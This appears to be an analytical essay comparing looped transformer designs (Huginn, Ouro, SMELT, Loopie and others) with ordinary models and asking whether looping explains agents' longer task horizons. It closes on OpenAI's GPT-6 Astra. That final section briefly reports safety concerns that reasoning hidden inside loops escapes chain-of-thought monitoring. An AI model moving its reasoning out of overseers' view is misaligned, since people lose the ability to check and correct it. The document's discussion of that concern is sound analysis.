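Reasoning models also do more computation at run time, and Ord has argued that this accounts for much of the recent progress. Comparing V3 and R1 gives evidence against the simplest version of that view, since R1 wrote far more than V3 and performed only slightly better. But METR described R1's reasoning as long and rambling, with a lot of repeated work. A model may have to learn in training how to use extra tokens well on a long task, in which case it makes little sense to ask whether training or run-time computation explains the progress.

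Better harnesses helped in some cases. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) found that the simple harness it used for most leading models didn't work well for V3. METR switched to one in which the model proposes six commands, rates each twice and runs the one with the highest average, and V3 improved significantly. METR also ran GPT-4 and o3 in different harnesses. Still, it tries to find a suitable harness for every model, including the older ones, so better harnesses seem unlikely to explain most of a tenfold increase within a year.

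Model size is harder to rule out as an explanation, although the uneven gains count against it. Extra parameters should help with work that needs judgment as well as with coding and mathematics, where Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with the progress. METR's June data also include two Qwen models with 72 billion parameters each, neither of them a reasoning model. The newer one had a horizon of 5.2 minutes and the older one 2.2, so better training more than doubled the horizon without an increase in size.

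The natural test of size would be a much larger model without reasoning training. OpenAI released such a model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, and it was the company's largest at the time. METR received an early version a week before the release, but its June data include horizons for o1 and o3, not GPT-4.5.

Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with the newer Qwen model gives weak evidence that size matters. V3 has about nine times as many parameters and had a horizon 3.6 times as long, but different companies trained the two models on different data. V3 also uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, roughly half as many as the Qwen model, so it does less computation per token. If size explains V3's longer horizon, the benefit probably came from what the extra parameters store.

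## Huginn: one model run with few loops or many

The comparisons so far have varied a model's size or its training. Testing the third explanation, that models improve when they repeat more computation before each word, requires changing only serial depth. Huginn, an open looped transformer, allows this because users can choose the number of loops. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained it with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens (*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, 2025). The same model answered much better with more loops, though most of the improvement came in the first 16.

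### How the loop works

Huginn has eight layers. Two opening layers encode the input, four middle layers run in a loop, and two closing layers turn the result into a prediction. As equations:

*e* = P(*x*)

*s*₀ = random numbers from a normal distribution

*s*ᵢ = R(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁) for *i* = 1, 2, …, *r*

*p* = C(*s*ᵣ)

The opening layers P encode the text *x* as *e*. The looped block R takes *e* and the current state *s*, a list of 5,280 numbers for each token, and produces the next state. After *r* loops, the closing layers C convert the state into *p*, a probability for every possible next token.

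Huginn receives the encoded input again on every loop, and an old method for finding square roots illustrates why. The method finds the square root of *a* by starting with any positive guess *s* and repeatedly replacing it with (*s* + *a*/*s*)/2. If *a* is 2, a guess of 5 becomes 2.7, then 1.72, 1.44 and 1.41. Every step must use *a*, because otherwise the result could depend only on the first guess. The method also reaches the same answer from any positive guess. Huginn starts from random numbers to encourage this property, and in tests its state followed similar paths from different starting points.

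With *r* loops, Huginn has an effective depth of 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers, which is 8 layers for one loop and 132 for 32 loops. The looped block contains about 1.5 billion parameters. Running it 32 times takes about as much computation per token as running an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

### Random loop counts and the stopping rule

During training, Geiping and colleagues drew a new loop count at random for each step:

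*r* = 1 + Poisson(e^*τ*), where *τ* is normal with mean ln 32 − 1/8 and standard deviation 1/2

The number of loops drawn averages about 32. Most draws are somewhat lower and a few are much higher, so the model has to produce usable predictions at many depths. To save memory, training adjusted the looped block using only the last eight loops.

Two earlier attempts at training failed. In one, repeated mixing of information made the states of all tokens nearly identical. In the other, the model learned not to use the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. The third attempt succeeded with a lower learning rate and a different way of rescaling the numbers between layers.

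Huginn has no trained mechanism for deciding when to stop looping. The user can set a fixed number of loops or stop when the predictions after two successive loops barely differ, meaning that the KL divergence between them, which is zero for identical probability distributions, falls below 0.0005. Under this rule, Huginn used 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. On GSM8K, the collection of school mathematics problems, the rule slightly lowered the score of a version of Huginn averaged from several late checkpoints, from 46.6% to about 44.4%.

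An older looped model did learn when to stop. In *Universal Transformers* (2018), Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues applied one shared block repeatedly and trained the model to choose the number of repetitions for each token. They tested it on bAbI, a set of 20 tasks that ask questions about short stories. The model averaged 2.3 repetitions per token when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. A single model trained on all 20 tasks, using the larger training set, had an average error of 0.3%, compared with 22.1% for an ordinary transformer. But learned stopping slightly worsened translation, and *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) reports that later versions often dropped it. One later group found the mechanism unstable and sensitive to its settings.

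### Scores from 1 to 32 loops

The table shows the percentage of questions Huginn answered correctly after full training. SciQ contains questions about scientific facts, ARC has an easy and a hard set of school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects.

| Test | Guessing | 1 loop | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
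|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 25 | 47.1 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| ARC, easy set | 25 | 34.9 | 49.1 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 29.3 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| ARC, hard set | 25 | 24.1 | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| MMLU | 25 | 23.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

On GSM8K, where Huginn wrote out its reasoning, its score rose from 0% with one loop to 34.8% with 32 loops. The 32-loop score was 42.1% when the answer's format was scored less strictly. Geiping and colleagues show the scores for loop counts in between only in a chart.

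Easy questions need fewer loops. The SciQ score is close to its maximum after 8 loops, while the MMLU score is still no better than guessing. Going from 16 loops to 32 adds less than a percentage point on every test in the table and roughly halves the speed, from 380 tokens per second to 201 in the researchers' test. The first version of the paper by Geiping and colleagues reported that HellaSwag rose from 48.7% at 16 loops to 65.2% at 32, which made the later loops look far more useful than they do in the corrected table.

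Loops beyond 32 add little. Geiping and colleagues ran the model on the hard ARC set with up to 1,024 loops, or 4,100 effective layers, and accuracy stayed between 37% and 38%. The model did remain stable, though, at depths far beyond those used in training.

The number of loops after which accuracy stops improving also depends on how much text is in the prompt. On the hard ARC set, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, after about 20 with one solved example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. This result comes closest to suggesting that more loops would help agents, which have long contexts, but solved examples of short questions are very different from the history of a long task.

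### An ordinary model trained on the same text

The scores at one loop exaggerate the benefit of looping, because the formula for loop counts almost never produces a one, so Huginn was hardly trained to answer after a single loop. A better comparison is with an ordinary model that has the same eight layers and number of parameters but always ran the middle layers once. Geiping and colleagues trained such a model on 180 billion tokens and compared it with Huginn at the same point in its training.

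| Test | Ordinary model | Huginn, 1 loop | Huginn, 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 73.2 | 54.1 | 80.6 |
| ARC, easy set | 46.4 | 34.0 | 53.6 |
| HellaSwag | 37.3 | 29.2 | 48.8 |
| ARC, hard set | 27.0 | 23.7 | 29.2 |
| MMLU | 24.2 | 23.5 | 25.6 |
| GSM8K, strict scoring | 1.8 | 0.0 | 9.0 |

On the easy ARC set, Huginn scores almost 20 points higher with 32 loops than with 1, but about 12 of those points only bring it up to the ordinary model's score. The remaining 7 are a fairer estimate of what looping added.

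Geiping and colleagues conclude that looping helps most on harder tasks. Huginn's GSM8K score, five times the ordinary model's, supports this, but the other tests don't clearly do so. The gain was 2 points on the hard ARC questions, 7 on the easy ones, and 7 on SciQ, which mostly requires recalling facts. Both models were close to guessing on the hard ARC questions at this stage, so a difference may have been hard to see.

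Training the ordinary model also took far less computation. Huginn needed roughly nine times as much per token, about the same as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. The comparison therefore shows that extra serial computation can help when the number of parameters stays fixed, but not that looping is the best use of that computation. Geiping and colleagues said that comparisons at equal computation were still needed, and other groups have since made some.

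Their results do include one rough comparison of this kind, between Huginn and a version of OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Both had been trained on 800 billion tokens. The larger model scored much higher on MMLU (59.5% to 31.4%) and the hard ARC set (54.7% to 38.2%). Huginn scored higher on GSM8K with written reasoning (32.6% to 26.8%) and on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs (23.2% to 17.7%). This fits the idea that parameters store knowledge while loops help with reasoning. However, Huginn's training text was weighted heavily towards code and mathematics, which could produce the same pattern even if the loops didn't help.

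Geiping and colleagues also gave the models a relevant fact before each question in OpenBookQA, another science test. Huginn improved by 11 points, which they take as a sign that it reasons well but has memorised less. But Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model that doesn't loop, improved by 12.6 points, so the gain isn't specific to looped models.

### Why serial depth can matter

Complexity theory gives a reason to expect depth to help with some problems. One example is finding the final order of five books on a shelf after a list of instructions, each of which rearranges them. A person would carry out the instructions one at a time, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the instructions in parallel.

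Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that enough simple processors can solve together in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is. Adding up a list of numbers is in this class. The bookshelf problem, solving systems of linear equations, and checking whether a path connects two points in a network with one-way links are probably outside it, though this depends on standard conjectures that nobody has proved. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) confirms that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

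The same parallelism makes transformers fast to train, and Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel design will have similar limits. But these limits apply only to exact solutions for inputs of unlimited length, so a model with enough layers may handle every input it receives in practice.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) later calculated how many layers are enough. Their method combines the rearrangement instructions in pairs, so eight become four, then two, then one. This takes three rounds instead of eight, and 1,024 instructions take ten. They proved that a looped transformer can do this for a list of *n* instructions by repeating a block of eight layers log₂ *n* times, rounded up. A similar method checks for paths in a network by finding connections of length one, two, four, eight and so on.

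An ordinary transformer can use the same method with 4 log₂ *n* + 5 layers, again rounding the logarithm up. Merrill and Sabharwal estimate that a 32-layer model can handle 107 instructions and an 80-layer model 440,000. With the rounding, the formula guarantees only 64 and about 262,000, but either way a modest increase in depth allows far longer inputs.

These proofs show that suitable parameters exist but not that training will find them, so Merrill and Sabharwal also trained small ordinary models on a version of the bookshelf problem. They measured the longest list of rearrangements on which each model was at least 95% accurate. Their fitted line implies that 12 layers can handle about 55 rearrangements and 24 layers about 313. Making a 6-layer model eight times wider, which multiplies the parameters in its layers by roughly 64, raised the length only from about 9 to 30. For this kind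 of problem, depth matters more than the number of parameters. But the problem is an extreme case, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that width may matter more for tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

A chain of thought is another way around the limit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the benefit depends on how many tokens the model writes. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the chain of thought adds little or nothing. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve the bookshelf problem by writing down the order after each instruction. If it grows as a power of the length, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a comparable number of steps (the class P).

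Loops take fewer steps on the bookshelf problem, where 10 rounds can replace about 1,000 written steps, but a long chain of thought can solve problems that a logarithmic number of loops probably can't. Agents already write thousands of tokens, so the theory gives no reason to think they lack serial computation over a whole task. It suggests only that loops could help with the computation between one token and the next. Huginn with a fixed 32 loops is still subject to the theoretical limit, because it is then a 132-layer model. To escape the limit, the number of loops would have to grow with the input.

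### What happens inside the loops

If loops worked like a hidden chain of thought, intermediate results should appear in Huginn's state before the final answer. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for this in small sums such as 2 × 3 + 1, where 6 should appear before 7. For 67 sums that Huginn had answered correctly, they converted the state after each layer application into a ranking of possible next tokens. Both numbers rose quickly in the ranking during the early loops, and the final answer was generally above the intermediate one. The order switched around loop 6 in most examples, which might mean that the model was revising its answer, but they found no clear sequence of steps.

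Lu and colleagues also told Huginn to answer GSM8K problems without writing any reasoning. It scored 3.1% with 4 loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. With written reasoning, it scored 24.9%, or 38.1% under more lenient scoring. The large gain on GSM8K in the original experiment therefore depended on both loops and written reasoning. More loops seem to have made the written steps more reliable but not unnecessary.

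In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) found behaviour that looks more like deliberation. They gave Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions and recorded its preferred answer after each of 30 loops. Asked what kind of animal a starfish is, Huginn first spread its probability over all the options, then favoured "fish", and finally settled on "echinoderm". It changed its answer in this way in 32% of cases. In 72% of these changes, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 33% expected from choosing among the three wrong options at random. The new answer was correct 52% of the time. Huginn also took 54% more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

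Cui and Ye describe this as a search that the model learned without instruction. The pattern is real, but some of it may come from how Huginn was trained. They treat the reading after every loop as exact because Huginn trained with varying loop counts, yet well under 1% of training steps stopped within the first five loops. The even spread at the start may be partly because the closing layers were rarely trained on such early states. It is also unclear whether changing the answer made the model more accurate. Accuracy was 34% higher when the answer changed, but those cases could have been different kinds of questions.

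These results may be compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, because Huginn could be good at comparing four visible options without being good at a sum, where each step needs the previous result. The results also depend on how the state is read. Lu and colleagues found that a state could look like meaningless words under one method and relevant numbers under another, depending on which of the four looped layers had just run. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that converting the state directly into a token matched Huginn's next token at only 15–25% of positions at every depth in the loop, compared with 63% after the closing layers. Hidden steps could therefore exist in a form that these methods miss.

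According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), many other looped models settle into a similar, constant cycle, in which each loop goes through the same stages as the full depth of an ordinary model. Such a cycle would explain why extra loops eventually stop changing the answer.

### Short problems and long tasks

None of these experiments tests a long-horizon task. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and GSM8K and HumanEval require only short written solutions. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on passages of 4,096 tokens and didn't train it to use tools. In agent work, the output of a few commands could fill a passage that long.

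More loops might still help an agent by making each step more accurate, which would let it finish longer tasks. But the experiments on execution showed that fewer mistakes on separate short problems don't guarantee fewer mistakes after hundreds of steps. Huginn's results also don't show whether loops help a model notice and recover from errors. To find out, researchers would have to train a looped model as an agent and vary only its loop count on long tasks.

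## Looped and ordinary models compared at equal cost

Huginn beat an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, but training it took about nine times as much computation per token. A developer could have used that computation to train a bigger model or to train on more text. Simple looped designs usually do worse than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. The best looped designs of 2026 do slightly better, with a gain about equal to that from 7 to 22% more training computation.

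### What a loop saves and what it costs

Running a language model requires at least three things: memory for its parameters, computation for every token, and memory for the KV cache. The cache stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each earlier token so that the model can use earlier text without processing it again. It grows with the length of the text and often limits how much an agent can keep in its context.

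Looping saves only parameters. Nanbeige4.2-3B, from the Chinese company Boss Zhipin, has about 3 billion parameters in its 22 layers and runs them twice.

| Design | Layer applications | Parameters in layers | Computation per token | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 layers, run once | 22 | 3 billion | 1× | 1× |
| 22 layers, run twice | 44 | 3 billion | 2× | 2× |
| 44 separate layers | 44 | 6 billion | 2× | 2× |

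Raschka explains that the cache doubles because each layer receives different input on the second pass and so produces different keys and values. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the developer's report, says that using one cache for both passes halved the memory but made the model worse, so the released version keeps a separate cache for each pass.

That extra memory matters for agents. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, fixed five bugs that stopped the model from running on Apple computers, but the model still couldn't handle agent tasks on a machine with 32 GiB of memory. The second pass roughly doubled the peak memory needed for attention. Processing the prompt in chunks made room for a context 2.7 times as long.

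### Ouro's parity with larger models

Ouro is probably the best-known example of a small looped model matching larger ones. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that run all their layers four times, and reports that they match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most tests. In the table, BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks and MATH500 contains competition mathematics.

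| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!* that a 2.6-billion-parameter model run four times should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters. Ouro 2.6B therefore does more computation per token than the 8-billion-parameter model it roughly matches, although it has fewer parameters.

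Even with four loops, though, the larger Ouro used less than a third of the training computation of Qwen3-8B, because it trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion. But the two developers used different text, so the comparison can't show how much of Ouro's performance comes from looping. The later stages of Ouro's training contained a lot of mathematics and worked solutions, which could explain much of its 29-point lead on MATH500.

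Running Ouro for more loops than it was trained with doesn't improve its accuracy. The smaller model's MMLU score rises from 41.2% with one loop to 67.5% with four, then falls to 64.5% with eight. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the reasoning version of the larger model scores 70.3% with three loops, 64.7% with four and 39% with eight. Huginn, which was trained with randomly chosen loop counts, kept its accuracy at much higher loop counts.

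### Simple loops against equal computation

A fairer test trains the looped and ordinary models on the same text. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a model that runs 24 layers three times with two ordinary models: a 24-layer model with the same number of parameters, and a 72-layer model that does the same computation per token. After training on 839 billion tokens, the looped model scored 5.5 percentage points higher than the 24-layer model on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. It did worse than the 72-layer model.

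Schwethelm and colleagues estimated that running a block of layers *r* times contributed about as much as *r*⁰·⁴⁶ separate blocks, according to the summary in *SMELT* (2026). Two runs are equivalent to about 1.4 blocks and four runs to about 1.9, although four runs take as much computation as four blocks. The looped models also had fewer parameters than the ordinary ones, so the shortfall may come from having fewer parameters rather than from repetition itself.

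Looping only the tokens that need it can reduce computation. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added a router, a small trained component that selects which tokens go through the shared layers again. The table compares the paper's designs at the same total training computation. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Design | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Average test score |
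|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 315 million | 20 billion | 2.782 | 42.3% |
| Two loops for every token | 167 million | 20 billion | 2.808 | 42.6% |
| Four loops for every token | 98 million | 19 billion | 2.878 | 41.0% |
| Up to two loops, with router | 167 million | 27 billion | 2.751 | 43.1% |
| Up to four loops, with router | 98 million | 30 billion | 2.820 | 41.6% |

Models that looped every token had a higher loss than the ordinary model, and more loops made it worse. The two-loop model with a router did better than the ordinary model despite having about half the parameters. The router lets some tokens skip later loops, and the saved computation was used to train on 35% more text, so some of the gain comes from skipping computation. An ordinary model that skipped layers for easy tokens would have been a fairer comparison.

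The result also depends on model size. Bae and colleagues repeated the comparison at four sizes with up to three loops. The ordinary model did better at 135 million parameters, but from 360 million to 1.7 billion the looped model with a router matched or beat it, especially on small and medium training budgets. They suspect that sharing parameters left the smallest model with too few. Since the result changed with size, the findings at 1.7 billion parameters might not hold for today's largest models.

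### SMELT and Loopie

Holding computation fixed usually leaves the looped model with fewer parameters, so it is hard to tell whether looping or the smaller number of parameters caused the result. Mixture-of-experts models can avoid this problem. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so adding experts increases the number of parameters without adding much computation.

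In *SMELT*, researchers from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other groups used this to match computation, parameters and KV cache all at once. One of their ordinary models has 12 layers with 192 experts each. The looped version runs the middle six layers twice, for 18 layer applications. To offset the added computation, the researchers cut the width of the layers from 1,280 numbers per token to 1,056, since computation grows roughly with the square of the width. They then raised the number of experts to 288 to restore the lost parameters and adjusted the attention to keep the cache about the same size. The looped model ended up with 2.9% more computation per token and 0.4% more parameters than the ordinary one.

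The researchers trained 16 such pairs, with up to 54 billion parameters, and measured each at six points in training. They then fitted curves to estimate how much computation each design needs to reach a given loss. The looped design needed 6.8 to 10% less computation at a budget of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and 14.7 to 18% less at 10²¹. These savings are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 8 to 28% for the largest. The estimated saving grows with the budget, but in two of three cases the projection to 10²² operations is too uncertain to rule out no saving. Even 10²² is small by current standards, since training Ouro 2.6B took roughly 50 times as much.

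An 18% saving in computation has the same effect as having 22% more of it. If a developer's computation triples every year, that equals about two months of growth. The saving would be useful to a company that spends billions on training, but it is far too small on its own to explain a tenfold increase in time horizons within a year.

Gains may be larger than average on the kind of work agents do. The saving was greatest on code, at 20.4%, against 14.8% on web text. Prediction also improved about 1.5 times as much on documents of more than 256 tokens as on shorter ones. Neither adding experts nor enlarging the ordinary model favoured long documents in this way. In a bracket-matching task, the most important part of the attention mechanism put 24% of its weight on the relevant examples during the first pass and 85% during the second. If a second pass also helps an agent find the right line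 in a long history, it could help more on long tasks than it does on average. This is speculative, because the training passages had at most 4,096 tokens.

Gao and colleagues tested looping in a larger training run with a model called Loopie. It has 20 billion parameters, uses 2 billion of them for each token, and runs each of its 27 layers twice before moving on to the next. They compared it with an ordinary model that has 48 layers and 30 billion parameters, and uses 3 billion per token. They trained both on 800 billion tokens. Loopie's average score on eight short tests was lower at first, but it passed the ordinary model's after about 600 billion tokens and stayed higher. Gao and colleagues found the same advantage in four smaller pairs of models.

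The researchers matched the two models by training time rather than by the amount of arithmetic. Loopie has fewer layers to store, which frees memory on each chip. The researchers used that memory to process twice as many examples at once, which made the chips work more efficiently, and used the time saved to train a bigger model. They estimate that Loopie does about 42% more arithmetic in its layers than the ordinary model. Developers pay for time on the chips, so the comparison is sensible for someone deciding what to build. It is weaker evidence that looping itself makes better use of computation, because part of the gain comes from how the training software uses memory.

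Raschka concludes from the SMELT results that looping is worthwhile at a fixed budget. That seems right for carefully adjusted mixture-of-experts models, but the simple loops in the other experiments performed worse than ordinary models.

### Loops for reasoning, parameters for facts

An average score can also hide a trade-off between reasoning and knowledge. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size* (also published as *Beyond Parameters*). They trained models with 5 and 20 million parameters to memorise 640,000 random numbers. Running the layers two or three times hardly changed how much the models stored, but adding parameters increased it.

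The reasoning test used invented mathematics problems that take 15 operations to solve, such as working out the number of backpacks in one classroom from the numbers in several others. A four-layer model solved 46.3% of them when it ran its layers once and 62.05% when it ran them twice, though the second pass doubled the computation.

The memory measurement records how confident the model's predictions are but not whether they are correct, so a model that was confidently wrong would seem to remember a lot. The Ouro paper avoided this problem by training small models on invented biographies and scoring the correct answers. It also found no benefit from looping, since models stored about two bits per parameter with or without it. This makes the conclusion fairly secure for small models. If the same rate held for Nanbeige4.2-3B, its layers could store about 750 megabytes of facts, and 44 separate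 layers could store twice as much.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues also compared the models' reasoning at equal computation. The models had to work out nested sums with up to 24 operations without writing intermediate steps. Every design in the table performs 12 layer applications.

| Design | Accuracy on the longest sums |
|---|---|
| 12 separate layers | 34.8% |
| 6 layers, run twice | 35.1% |
| 3 layers, run four times | 92.2% |
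| 2 layers, run six times | 78.0% |

This is the strongest result for looping at equal compute, but greater serial depth can't explain it, because all four models have the same depth. The ordinary model has to learn the rules of arithmetic separately in several layers, while the looped model can learn them once and reuse them. Looping may therefore help by making a repeated procedure easier to learn. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports a similar but much smaller advantage. On simple reasoning tasks, adding depth through loops improved accuracy 1.19 times as much as adding it through new layers.

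Agents need both facts and reasoning. A small looped model that lacks a fact about the software could use tools to look it up, but each search adds steps and fills the context, and a looped model already uses more compute per token. The model must also detect that the fact is missing. Looping therefore seems most useful to agents when the files they are working with already contain the necessary facts.

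### Why loop counts have fallen

Huginn averaged about 32 loops in training, Ouro started with eight and ended with four, and Nanbeige4.2-3B, Loopie and the SMELT models all use two. The larger models use fewer loops, but size is probably not the reason. Bae and colleagues got better results with two loops than with three or four in models with no more than 167 million parameters. Two loops also worked best in one of the smaller SMELT models, where adding a third or fourth meant making the layers narrower to stay within the compute budget. Loop counts fell because developers began to account for the compute each loop uses.

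More loops can still be worthwhile when the number of parameters is the only limit. Prairie and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed and found that the best loop count rose with the training budget. Gao and colleagues also say that higher loop counts may be useful where computation at run time is cheap.

Training also becomes less stable with more loops. With eight loops, Ouro's loss sometimes spiked, and the size of its training updates swung up and down. Zhu, Wang and colleagues suspect that repeated passes amplify small disturbances. If each pass made a disturbance 1.5 times as large, it would grow about 5-fold after four passes and 26-fold after eight. They reduced the loops to four, processed more text per update and chose a conservative learning rate. SMELT instead halved the change each looped layer makes per pass, so that two similar changes wouldn't add up to one that was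 too large. Nanbeige's developers also found that using more than two passes made training much slower and less stable, with little benefit.

### No matched test on agent tasks

None of these studies compares a looped model with a matched ordinary one on agent tasks, although that would be the most direct test of whether repeated computation helps with long tasks. SMELT includes suitable pairs but tests them on text prediction and short questions. Loopie's published results cover knowledge, general reasoning, programming problems and mathematics.

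Nanbeige4.2-3B comes closest because its developers built it as an agent. They report that it beats Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B on a range of agent benchmarks. Even with two passes, it probably does less computation per token than either, so extra computation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Its training is a more obvious explanation. During fine-tuning, the developers raised the maximum length of the examples from 64,000 tokens to 256,000 in three stages, while the share of agent work rose from 5.7% to 68.9%. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded good intermediate steps as well as final results. Without an ordinary model trained the same way, nobody can tell how much the second pass contributed.

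Looping can also interfere with reinforcement learning. Ouro decides for each token when to stop looping, but the fast software that generates attempts during training is designed for every token to take the same path. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried two ways around this, and neither improved the model. One method used four loops for every token, which removed the mismatch, so it may have failed because such small models had little left to gain. Nanbeige4.2-3B and Loopie always use two loops, and their developers report gains from reinforcement learning.

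A matched test might find only a small difference. If looping reduced an agent's error rate per step from 1% to 0.9%, the length of task it could finish half the time would rise from 69 steps to 77, assuming no error correction. To explain a large part of recent progress, looping would have to prevent far more errors than that or help agents recover from them.

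## GPT-6 Astra: what was reported and what OpenAI said

Researchers outside the big AI companies have tested looped designs on fairly small models and short problems. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, may be a frontier model with a looped design, and it does much better than its predecessor on several tests of long tasks. OpenAI has said little about the model's design, but what it has said makes a very deep loop unlikely.

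### The report, the reply and the release

The claim that recurrent depth improved Astra's performance comes from The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, published on the evening of 1 September. Reece's blog post *Astra* (2026), published the next day, quotes a reply by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

In his reply, which Raschka quotes in full, Pachocki complained of "confused reporting" and wrote that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not say in the reply whether Astra has a loop.

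Other statements came closer to confirming that Astra uses looping. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping so that people could still read the model's reasoning. It also reports safety experts' objections that reasoning inside a loop leaves no text to check and that other developers may take the technique further. Raschka, writing after the release, still called the loop highly likely but unconfirmed. That seems fair, though Kahn's account makes it unlikely that Astra has no loop at all.

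| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Astra uses recurrent depth | The Information | Reported; OpenAI staff said its use was limited |
| About 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in training | Nvidia's chief executive, according to Raschka | Reported |
| Better training and data explain most of the gain | Raschka | Inferred |
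| Astra has a particular number of loops | Outside observers | Guesswork |

Pachocki promised more details about the architecture, according to Kahn. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out with the model. Its change log, which runs to 29 September, covers safety tests, corrected health scores and new products, but not the architecture. Pachocki also published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, about monitoring what models write as they reason. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two top-ranked models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. That result is some evidence of what the newer model can do, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI changed the loop.

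### How much depth the reply allows

Pachocki presumably used "the depth of the computation graph" to mean serial depth for a single token. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's number of layers, but if we assume an illustrative 100, Astra could perform 50 to 200 layer applications per token. It could reach 200 by running 50 layers four times or 100 layers twice, or by having 200 separate layers and no loop. Raschka also points out the last possibility.

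The reply does rule out a large-scale model like Huginn. If Astra ran 100 layers 32 times, it would perform 3,200 layer applications, sixteen times the limit.

METR put GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes, and Faisal reports one of about a working week for recent models such as Astra. That is an increase of nearly 700 times, while depth per token has at most doubled. The two horizons come from different sets of tasks, but no plausible correction for that would close so large a gap. Doubling the depth can still matter a lot on some problems, but even in an extreme case, Merrill and Sabharwal's experiment with rearranged lists, it raised the length a model could handle only about sixfold.

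The reply is less informative about the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Sol was OpenAI's leading public model when Pachocki wrote, so the reply probably covers it too. If Sol has half GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's depth, Astra is four times as deep as Sol. Astra could also be shallower than Sol. An increase in depth could therefore have contributed to Astra's gains over Sol, even though it can't explain most of the progress since GPT-4.

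### What OpenAI credits

In its release post, OpenAI attributes Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and does not name an architecture. The system card's section on training is just as general, describing reinforcement learning that teaches models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, gives a context window of 1.05 million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens, but neither figure indicates the number of parameters or layers.

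One sentence in the system card touches on Astra's design. Astra is much better than Sol at following instructions about what to write in its chain of thought, and OpenAI is "quite confident" that this change is not "differentially due to any architectural changes". This wording leaves open whether there were any such changes. The statement also concerns the model's control over its written reasoning, so it is not evidence that the design had no effect on long-task performance.

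OpenAI says a little more about what it trained the model to do. The release post mentions "targeted training for professional environments". It also says that earlier models sometimes treated a message sent mid-task as a new goal and lost track of the original request. Astra is better at adding the new requirement and continuing the task. A model with the earlier fault could fail a long task even if it could do every step, and training on interrupted tasks is an obvious remedy. Raschka cites reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs so that models could practise using a real operating system during reinforcement learning.

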